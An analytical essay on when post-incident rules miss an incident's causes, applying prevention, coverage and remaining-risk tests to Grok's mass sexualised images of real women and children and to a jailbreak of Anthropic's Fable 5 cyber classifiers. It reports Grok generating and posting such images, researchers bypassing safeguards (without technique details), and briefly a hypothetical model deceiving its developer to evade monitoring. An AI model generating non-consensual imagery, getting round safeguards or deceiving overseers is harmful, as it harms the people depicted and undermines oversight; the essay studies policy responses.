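# When the rules adopted after an AI incident do not address its cause

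## What counts as a mismatch, and how to test for one

Governments write many of their safety rules after something has gone wrong. Sometimes there is a mismatch, meaning that lawmakers justify a rule by a particular event but the rule acts on none of that event's important causes. Critics have alleged mismatches for decades over aviation security, medicines and encryption, and since 2025 over several AI incidents. It is easy to allege a mismatch on weak grounds, because almost every rule leaves something out and the first news reports almost never mention all of an event's causes.

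The *trigger* is the event that puts a problem on the political agenda. A *cause* is a condition without which the event would not have happened, or would have done less harm. The *lever* is what a rule acts on, such as a product, an actor, a technology or a procedure. A mismatch occurs when lawmakers cite a trigger for a rule whose lever affects none of the trigger's important causes.

In an invented example, a fault in the wiring behind a nightclub's stage sets a curtain alight. The fire lasts only ten minutes, but forty people die at the two rear exits, which the manager had chained shut to stop guests letting friends in without paying. News footage shows candles on every table, and within a month parliament bans candles in nightclubs. The fire is the trigger, and candles are the lever. The causes include the wiring, the curtain and, above all, the chained exits.

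### Why "the cause" is rarely single

The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been no inflammable material nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie takes the experts to mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire, and that no other such set was present on that occasion.

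Mackie wrote A for the short-circuit, X for the other conditions that had to accompany it, and Y for any other combination that would have set the house on fire. A fire breaks out if and only if "(A and X) or Y" holds, but neither A nor X is enough alone. Mackie called A an INUS condition, short for an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

The missing sprinkler belongs to the set just as the short-circuit does, so a law requiring sprinklers would address a cause of the fire just as much as a law on wiring would. Which member of the set people call "the cause" depends on their question. Mackie uses the example of influenza, where someone might ask what gives human beings the disease or why only some people catch it when the virus is already present. In the nightclub, the wiring explains why a fire broke out, and the chains explain why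 forty people died once it had started.

Accident investigators also sort causes by their distance from the harm. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), separates immediate causes (the blade, the dust) from underlying causes (unsafe acts and conditions) and root causes, which are mostly failures of management or planning. In one example, a man slips on a patch of oil because of poor maintenance, which is traced to missing supervision and then to managers who are not committed to safety. The boundaries between levels are rough, and the workbook lists a missing machine guard as an immediate cause but, two pages later, a removed guard as an underlying one. It recommends acting on all the levels, because fixing the immediate cause prevents only one sequence of events, while fixing a root cause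 can prevent a whole series.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) gives an example from radiotherapy. A flaw in a training programme may lead one staff member to position a patient wrongly and another to outline the anatomy incorrectly. Correcting either mistake leaves the flaw in place. The paper also describes "root cause seduction", people's habit of looking for a single cause and stopping once they find it.

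Organisational failures far from the scene can contribute to a disaster. In *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, Black (2014) compared five disasters, including the 2010 explosion that killed twenty-nine people at New Zealand's Pike River mine. Black found that individuals were often the immediate cause, but that their organisations had pushed them towards danger. At Pike River, production took priority over safety, and after funding cuts and a merger the state had two mining inspectors for the entire country. Similarly, the nightclub's owner might pay managers by ticket sales, and the city might not have inspected the building in six years. A rule may properly address any of these causes, whether or not it is the most visible or the deepest.

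### The three tests

The *prevention test* is whether the rule would have stopped the event or reduced the harm if it had been in force and people had obeyed it. The *coverage test* is whether the rule's legal scope includes the actor, the system and the setting of the event. The *remaining-risk test* identifies the causes that are still in place once the rule applies. Below are four possible responses to the nightclub fire. The prevention test is applied to each without regard to whom the rule binds.

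| Rule | Prevention | Coverage | Causes still in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban candles in nightclubs | Fails; no candle started the fire | Passes | Wiring, curtain, chains, lack of inspections |
| Ban locked exits in new buildings | Passes; most guests would have escaped | Fails; the club is in an old building | All of them, in this club |
| Require yearly wiring checks in every club | Passes, if the check finds the fault | Passes | Curtain, chains |
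| Inspect every club yearly, with power to close it | Probably passes | Passes | Chains that go up between visits |

The ban on locked exits targets the right thing but has the wrong scope, which lawmakers can fix by changing one clause. They would have to replace the candle ban with a rule that targets something else.

Existing law matters too. If the fire code already forbade chained exits, a second prohibition would add nothing, even if it looked good on paper, because the manager was already breaking the first one and the city had no one to check the doors.

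If a candle had started the fire instead, the ban would pass the prevention test, because without the candle there would have been no fire that night and nobody would have died. The ban would no longer be a mismatch in the strict sense, but it would still be a weak response, because the doors would still be chained when a cigarette or faulty plug started the next fire. This is why the definition is limited to *important* causes. One reasonable measure of a cause's importance is how many similar events would become rarer or milder if it were removed, and by that measure the chains matter far more than the candle. Applying the measure still requires judgement, since people can disagree about which events are similar.

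### Scope when the event involves an AI model

With AI, the result of the coverage test often depends on how people access the model. A *closed model* runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, so the developer can watch how people use it, refuse customers, change its safeguards or switch it off.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify them. These are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards away. A duty to monitor customers therefore does little to prevent misuse of a copy on a private computer. If the misused model's weights were never published, a limit on publishing weights does not address the cause.

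A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should make it refuse, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a fictional story. The right words can be enough, without a break-in or access to the parameters. Both kinds of model can be jailbroken, but only the developer of a closed one can change the safeguards for all users at once.

Legal definitions divide cases differently from these technical ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares what different laws count as an incident. Suppose a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, outside any test built to provoke this, and so raises the risk of catastrophe without hurting anyone. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, treats this as a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report. The European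 Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses, so the same event can pass the coverage test under SB 53 but fail it under the AI Act.

### Policy windows and proposals that were waiting

The candle ban reached parliament within a month. The standard account of where such rules come from is by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington for his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately. The first is problems, which officials notice through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, or disasters. The second is proposals. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood, and pressure from interest groups. A *policy window* is the short period in which an event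 or a political change lets someone join the three streams, giving a new law an unusually good chance of passing.

Policy proposals develop far more slowly than attention shifts. Kingdon, excerpted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, describes them floating for years in a "primeval soup" of specialists, who try them out over lunch, in papers and in draft bills. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes Kingdon as saying that when a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

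So Kingdon's model predicts that almost any disaster will be followed by *waiting proposals*, which somebody drafted or advocated before the event and then presented as the answer to it. A proposal's age is no evidence of a mismatch. A sprinkler bill that failed three times before the nightclub fire may be exactly the right law. But nobody designed a waiting proposal around this event, so somebody has to check whether it fits. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* summarises a case in which, according to the law professor Roberta Romano, nobody did. After the stock market decline of the early 2000s, the US Congress put corporate governance rules into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Romano traces some of them to earlier proposals that were now presented as tailor-made solutions, although research had found little support for their effectiveness.

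Kingdon called the event that draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*, and used the term broadly enough to include a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed it in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or revealing of possible harm. The harm falls on a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at practically the same time. Such an event is only "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will get, and many disasters open no policy window. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) lists what makes the difference: existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are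 ready to mobilise. A new statute doesn't prove that anyone learned from the event, since many statutes, as *During Disaster* notes, simply send more money to existing programmes.

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, observes that advocates in a policy window often argue that their measure would have prevented the event or reduced its harm. They are claiming that the measure passes the prevention test before anyone has applied the test.

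### What people confuse with a mismatch

A rule can address the cause of an incident but cost too much, as would a law closing every nightclub in the country, which would have saved the forty guests. The political scientists Anthony King and Ivor Crewe, whose definition of a policy "blunder" Black quotes, count a policy as a blunder if it misses its objectives completely, or if it achieves them at a wholly disproportionate cost or with serious collateral damage. Only the complete miss resembles a mismatch, which calls for replacing the rule rather than scaling it back to reduce its cost.

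Other reforms are deliberately broader than the event that prompted them. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act, passed a year later, changed how oil spills in general are prevented and handled. Suppose parliament responds to the nightclub fire with a new code that also covers hospital wards. The hospital chapter fails all three tests when applied to the nightclub fire, but it is a mismatch only if ministers claim it would have saved the people at the rear exits, not if they justify it by the danger of hospital fires.

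Governments also make rules while the cause is still unknown. The HSE workbook tells investigators to finish investigating before they look for solutions. That is sound advice for a factory, but a government may have to act sooner to protect people. Suppose the city shuts every club that used the same electrician while engineers search the ruins. That decision should be judged by what the city knew at the time, and what it does once the cause is known should be judged separately. Romano complains that legislators pass crisis laws before they understand the crisis and then seldom repeal them. A candle ban is a precaution if it lapses when the engineers report, but it is a mismatch if parliament has read that the wiring was at fault and keeps the ban as its answer to the fire.

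### What the tests cannot settle

All three tests need a list of causes, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that explanations for the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School included easy access to guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded school programmes. A law on video games passes the prevention test only if the video game explanation is right. People can also disagree about the harm. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the nuclear industry presented the accident as a success for its layered safety systems. Birkland once held that a focusing event narrows the range of plausible causes, but now argues that a large event becomes a symbol that each side interprets in its own way. While the cause is disputed, we can say only that the rule is a mismatch if one account is right and a fair response if another is.

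The prevention test can also be too strict. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* describes the necessary-condition test, a related test in law, as the most widely used criterion of causal contribution, but says critics find it over-inclusive, under-inclusive or both. In Mackie's cricket example, a wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman is injured. He cannot bat, his substitute drops a vital catch, and the team loses. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so remedying only one would not have changed the result, but remedying both would have won it. Likewise, the prevention test can make half of a good reform look useless. It can be too lenient as well, because it holds everything else fixed, and a person who means to do harm may choose another method once a rule blocks the first.

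Hindsight also distorts the prevention test. Wong and Pawlicki define hindsight bias as the tendency to overestimate one's ability to have foreseen an incident. The chains look like an obvious danger after the fire, but a week earlier they were one of thousands of breaches in the city. Anyone applying the test knows which failure mattered, while the lawmakers whose older rules failed to stop the fire did not. A failed test is therefore evidence that a rule did not fit an event, but only weak evidence about the competence or motives of its writers.

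The facts needed to test for a mismatch may be unavailable after an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues explain that investigators tracing the cause need records of what users typed, what the system did and which permissions changed, along with the company's own documents on safeguards and approvals. Even the firms that deploy a model may be unable to monitor some of this. If a developer keeps its records private, outsiders have to run the tests on the developer's account of what happened.

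## Grok's sexualised images and Britain's ban on nudification apps

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began sending real pictures of women and children to the X account of Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and asking it to remove their clothes or add bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. In January 2026 the British government responded with several measures. One was a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, but the ban as ministers first described it did not cover Grok.

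### How many images there were

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026) put Grok's output over nine days at more than 4.4 million images. By its conservative estimate, at least 41% of these, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, produced a higher estimate. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). With AI's help, they classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised and scaled that up to about 3 million, as a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. The Center's estimate is higher partly because it counted men and children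 as well as women and covered two more days, while the newspaper deliberately estimated low.

The Center also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. That is about half a percent of the total, so the estimate must be based on roughly a hundred pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the error.

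Neither figure is a count of crimes. Julia Lopez, the Conservative technology spokeswoman, told the Commons that some of the imagery was in a "legal grey area", according to *Social Media* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record.

### Why it happened

Unlike a nudification app, which has a single purpose, Grok is a general-purpose chatbot. Its safeguards were too weak to refuse requests for sexualised images, though stronger ones were possible. X first limited image editing to paying subscribers, which Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called "monetising abuse". According to Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, X said by 15 January that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

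Grok's link to X made the harm much worse. Its X account published the pictures it made on a network with 19 million users in Britain, while someone with a private app would have had to find an audience. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app went on undressing real people after X restricted the account, so weak safeguards could do damage without the public feed, though presumably fewer strangers saw the images.

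The users who typed the requests were also a cause, and the law can act against them. But the company had reason to expect such requests. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, said someone had reported the risk with Grok as early as July 2025 (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026).

### The ban as ministers first described it

On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X, and Kendall (2026) set out the government's plans in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, and Kendall would bring the offence of creating or requesting one into force that week. The government would also use the Crime and Policing Bill, then going through Parliament, to stop companies supplying tools "designed to create non-consensual intimate images". Kendall said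 this would mean "targeting the problem at its source".

The government had announced the ban before the Grok incident, in its strategy on violence against women and girls, and the Labour MP Jess Asato had campaigned for it. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, soon publicly questioned whether the ban fitted the incident.

Kendall wrote to Onwurah that the ban would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was to make fake nudes without consent, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). Onwurah replied that it was "unclear" whether this would cover "multi-purpose tools like Grok", according to Andrews's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK nonconsensual explicit deepfake ban*.

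In the Lords debate on 14 January recorded in Hansard's *Social Media* (2026), Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, said the ban would leave out general-purpose tools not designed "solely or principally" for nudification. She was answering the Conservative peer Baroness Shawcross-Wolfson, who had asked whether the ban would apply to every app that can nudify images or only to single-purpose ones, since developers could easily add other functions to get round it. The online safety charity SWGfL made the same objection, arguing that a service could call nudification a feature and bundle it with other tools.

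On Lloyd's description, the ban failed both the coverage test and the prevention test because it applied only to purpose-built apps. Even with all of those apps gone, X's users could still have sent their requests to Grok. The ban resembled the nightclub rule that forbade locked exits only in new buildings. The ban alone was a mismatch as an answer to Grok, but the January package as a whole was not, because its other parts acted on users and on X.

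### What the older laws covered

Lloyd's reason for the narrow scope was that AI has many uses, and the government thought regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". On this view, the law should punish the person who makes an abusive picture and the platform that spreads it, and mostly leave the general-purpose tool alone. This division of responsibility is defensible if the laws on users and platforms work.

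The law on sharing covered the event, because the Online Safety Act 2023 required X to take proactive steps against non-consensual intimate images, including pictures of people in their underwear. If X failed to meet this duty, the problem was compliance and enforcement, which a new offence would not fix.

Parliament had also passed a law against creating such images, in the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it applies to anyone who intentionally creates a fake intimate image of another person, or asks for one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief in it. Many Grok users were doing this, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until 6 February, after the peak had passed. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who had pushed for the law, said that she and survivors had been asking the government to enforce it since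 June.

The Online Safety Act also had a gap in scope. Kendall told MPs that it covered chatbots that search the live web or share content between users, but that officials had found others it did not cover. On 3 February Ofcom said the Act limited its power to investigate illegal images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading on the network, but its investigation excluded xAI, the company that built Grok. The European Commission also turned first to a law on platforms, and in January was looking into whether Grok had breached the Digital Services Act.

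Enforcement against X was slow. Kendall had said that the investigation must not take "months and months". On 14 October, nine months after opening it, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The procedure itself causes some delay, because Ofcom must let a company respond to a provisional decision before making a final one.

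### The wording Parliament passed

In January, critics had only ministers' descriptions of the government's clause. The government tabled the text on 23 February. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers in charge, Hanson and Levitt (2026), wrote that the offence would cover all intimate image generators, including "apps, websites, AI models, bots and more", whether or not the person shown had consented to their use.

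The bill became law on 29 April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 99, which came into force on 29 June, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", roughly meaning fakes that look like real intimate photographs. A thing, which can be an online service, counts as being for that use if a reasonable person would think so, "having regard to all the circumstances". Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to make such images without consent. The maximum penalty is three years in prison.

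The section does not contain Lloyd's phrase "solely or principally", so the Act does not exclude general-purpose tools, but it does not plainly include them. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence as covering a tool or service that "can generate" these images. That is broader than the Act, since a chatbot may be able to generate them even if nobody supplies it for that purpose.

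A related offence gives some support to a narrow reading. The same bill made it illegal to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to supply such a thing. In an explanatory note to an amendment, Kidron interpreted this as covering only models specifically designed for that purpose, and Lord Russell, another independent peer, called such models "the tip of the iceberg". If "for use" means "designed for" in one section, a defence lawyer will argue that it means the same in the other.

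However, a supplier is guilty of the child abuse offence only if somebody *made or adapted* the tool for the forbidden use. Under the nudification offence, it is enough to *supply* the tool for that use, whatever its designers intended, and the reasonable person may consider all the circumstances. In Grok's case, these would include millions of sexualised pictures posted in public over a matter of days, and a company that at first responded by charging for the feature. A prosecutor could argue that by then X was supplying an image generator of the forbidden kind. The argument would be much weaker on the day of a chatbot's release, before anyone had misused it.

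The defence also matters because a chatbot provider that wants to be safe from prosecution has to build and maintain safeguards, which Grok lacked. The final text, unlike the January version, therefore addresses an important cause of the event.

The section applies to acts committed abroad only if the defendant is a British national or a body formed under British law. xAI is American, so prosecutors would probably also have to show that it supplied Grok within England and Wales.

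### The power over chatbots, and the government's reply

Besides the new offence, the government announced on 16 February that it would bring all AI chatbots under online safety law, as DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) reported. It did this by giving ministers a power to extend the Online Safety Act through regulations, so the new duties would not exist until ministers wrote them.

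Kidron criticised this power in the Lords on 18 March (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). It applied to any internet service capable of generating AI content, but officials had told Kidron that they intended to narrow the definition later and could not guarantee which services would remain covered. It dealt only with illegal content, so it did not cover chatbots that manipulate children without breaking a specific law. It also had no deadline. Kidron proposed criminal offences for supplying a chatbot that produces certain illegal content or that nobody has assessed for risk. The Lords voted for chatbot offences against the government's wishes, and the bill returned to the Commons with both the power and the offences in it.

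Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, replied for the government in the Commons on 14 April (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She said the new power would require general-purpose chatbots "such as Grok" to remove non-consensual intimate images proactively or face action by Ofcom. Together with the new offence, she said, this would amount to "an effective ban on nudification tools". She argued that regulation suited the problem better than criminal law, partly because it would bind foreign companies, and that the offences Kidron proposed would not have covered image generators that make non-consensual pictures of women.

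The point about foreign companies is a good one, given the limits of section 99. But when Jones spoke about Grok, she relied on the chatbot power, which did not yet cover anything. Her reliance on it suggests that the government did not expect the offence alone to deal with general-purpose tools.

Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, objected that the approach still focused on taking content down after the harm. Dinenage said nobody designs aircraft by waiting for a crash before thinking about safety features. Jones agreed that such dangers needed designing out, but promised only a progress report. In January Lloyd had told peers that testing models for their ability to produce illegal images was voluntary. The bill gave approved testers a legal defence so that they would not commit a crime by checking, which Kidron called "permission, not obligation".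 A company could still release an image generator without first testing whether it would produce illegal images.

### A gap closed in fifteen weeks

In the fifteen weeks between Lloyd's answer in the Lords and the bill becoming law, the government dropped the sole-purpose limit and took a new power over chatbots. In December it had refused Owen's proposal for a 48-hour limit for taking images down, but the final Act requires companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of notification, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). That duty addresses the publication of images in the Grok incident, which a ban on tools would not have covered.

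It is hard to prove that the critics caused the change in wording. Hanson and Levitt credited the government's strategy and an amendment by Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer, without mentioning Onwurah. But the timing was favourable. Shawcross-Wolfson asked a yes-or-no question, and Lloyd's reply put the gap on the record while the pictures were still in the news. The government had not yet tabled its clause, so ministers could widen the ban without repealing anything or admitting that a law had failed. A suitable bill was already before the Lords, where several members had spent years on the subject and had amendments ready.

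Once the bill had passed, ministers faced no such pressure over the chatbot duties. They could still decide which services to include and when the duties would start, and in 2026 they only had to give Parliament a progress report by the end of the year.

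## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the order barring foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to keep its two newest models from all foreign nationals. Researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Unlike Britain's first response to Grok, the order targeted the right tool, but it restricted access by nationality, and the workaround would have worked just as well for an American. The government lifted the order eighteen days later, after Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, so it may have led to the repair despite being poorly matched to the problem.

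### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are closed and share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the public. Its protections included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. These classifiers were important because Anthropic had said that the hacking skills of Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release.

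Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past the safeguards within days and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June. Jassy added that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies, were a concern.

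The next day, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic left them up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline.

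Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Lutnick apparently intended this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him on a call that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

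The models came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

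### Why the order sorted people by nationality

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain civilian technologies abroad. According to the Act's text on FindLaw, the department can also impose temporary controls on emerging technologies by telling a company that it needs a licence. A letter that does this, called an "is-informed" letter, goes privately to one company and takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need.

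Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used the 2018 Act's power over emerging technologies.

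Lutnick's letter also cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which lets Commerce demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic was unlikely to get a licence. The letter went much further than the regulation's list of countries, covering every destination and every foreign person.

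Nationality matters inside the United States because of the rule on *deemed exports*. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents. It makes sense when a foreign engineer learns a secret manufacturing process in Ohio and could take it home. Applied to Fable 5, the rule did not bar an American criminal, but it did bar a British student in Boston and many of Anthropic's own researchers.

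The government may have had another reason for choosing this kind of order. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out because it was worried about who had Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Nationality is at least relevant to that problem. If the Post is right, officials already wanted the order because of concerns about access to Mythos, and the jailbreak allowed them to obtain it. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave the jailbreak as the reason.

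### Whether using a model on a server is an export

People who used Fable 5 sent it text and got text back. The weights stayed on the servers, so it is unclear whether anything was exported. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that probably nothing was. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. The bureau had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

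Commerce could reply that enough answers from a model do reveal how it works. In *distillation*, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the essay points out that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from them to the source code.

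In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework "facially plausible". On one theory, a model's answers are controlled technology if they contain the information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, whatever their answers contained. Rozenshtein also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, because the law had not traditionally covered it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

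Controlling only the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people best able to repair the safeguards. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

### How serious the jailbreak was

White House adviser David Sacks defended the order the day after it was issued. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports him saying that the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". IAPP's *The global implications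 of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that another official told Politico the government had turned to the controls only after "begging" Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call had included a deadline but no details. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". It said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt" new releases by every leading developer.

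Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities in tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

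In response to the point about other models, one official told Axios that they were not a national security threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Officials were worried about the capability behind the safeguards, while Anthropic was describing the little that had got past them. thezvi, who thinks the order was absurd, reports the best version of the officials' argument: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the problem is that the bear was out.

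The same post proposes testing the jailbreak on real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but weaker models cannot, to see whether the jailbreak lets Fable 5 do it. Anthropic's published comparison can't settle the question because it used the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which were easy. Anthropic does state that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos.

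The gap between Mythos and its rivals may also have been smaller than officials thought. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian cites a simulated multi-step cyberattack run by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and an earlier version of Mythos in three of ten. That difference means little with so few attempts, though Mythos 5 may have been better than the version the institute tested.

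### The order against the three tests

Nobody reported an attack that used the jailbreak, so the prevention test must apply to the harm officials feared. The results depend on whether one tests Lutnick's order or the shutdown it caused.

| | Prevention | Coverage | Causes still in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order as written: no foreign nationals | Mostly fails; the jailbreak works for Americans | Names the right company and model, but remote use may not be an export | The flaw in the safeguards |
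| The order in practice: no users at all | Passes for Fable 5; nobody can misuse a model that is offline | The same | Other capable models, and unrepaired software |

As written, the order barred the foreign intelligence officers it targeted. But Anthropic already blocked access from China, and a spy willing to break into a bank's computers would presumably also lie about being a US citizen. The order did nothing about the safeguards, so on paper it did not address the jailbreak.

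The order makes more sense if the real trigger was foreign access. Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. According to thezvi, The Verge traced the suspicion to a brief incident some weeks earlier.

In practice the order removed the danger from Fable 5 by making the model unavailable. Models of similar ability from other companies stayed on sale, and an order to one American company could not affect open-weight models that people had already downloaded. The software was also still vulnerable, and Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thought this made the order "aimed at the wrong target". By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws. While Mythos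 5 was offline, the people doing that work could not use one of their best tools.

### Whether the order forced the repair

Sacks said on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards, and then Lutnick withdrew the controls. This is what we would expect if the order had forced Anthropic to fix the jailbreak.

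Anthropic might have repaired the flaw anyway, since Amazon had reported it to the company before the government stepped in, and developers routinely update their classifiers. Stronger evidence that the pressure worked is that Anthropic blocked behaviour it still regarded as routine defensive work. The new classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which Fable 5 then passes to a weaker model. A company that had just filed to sell shares to the public would not ordinarily annoy its customers to prevent something it considered harmless, or at least not so fast. I think the order probably changed what Anthropic did, or when it did it.

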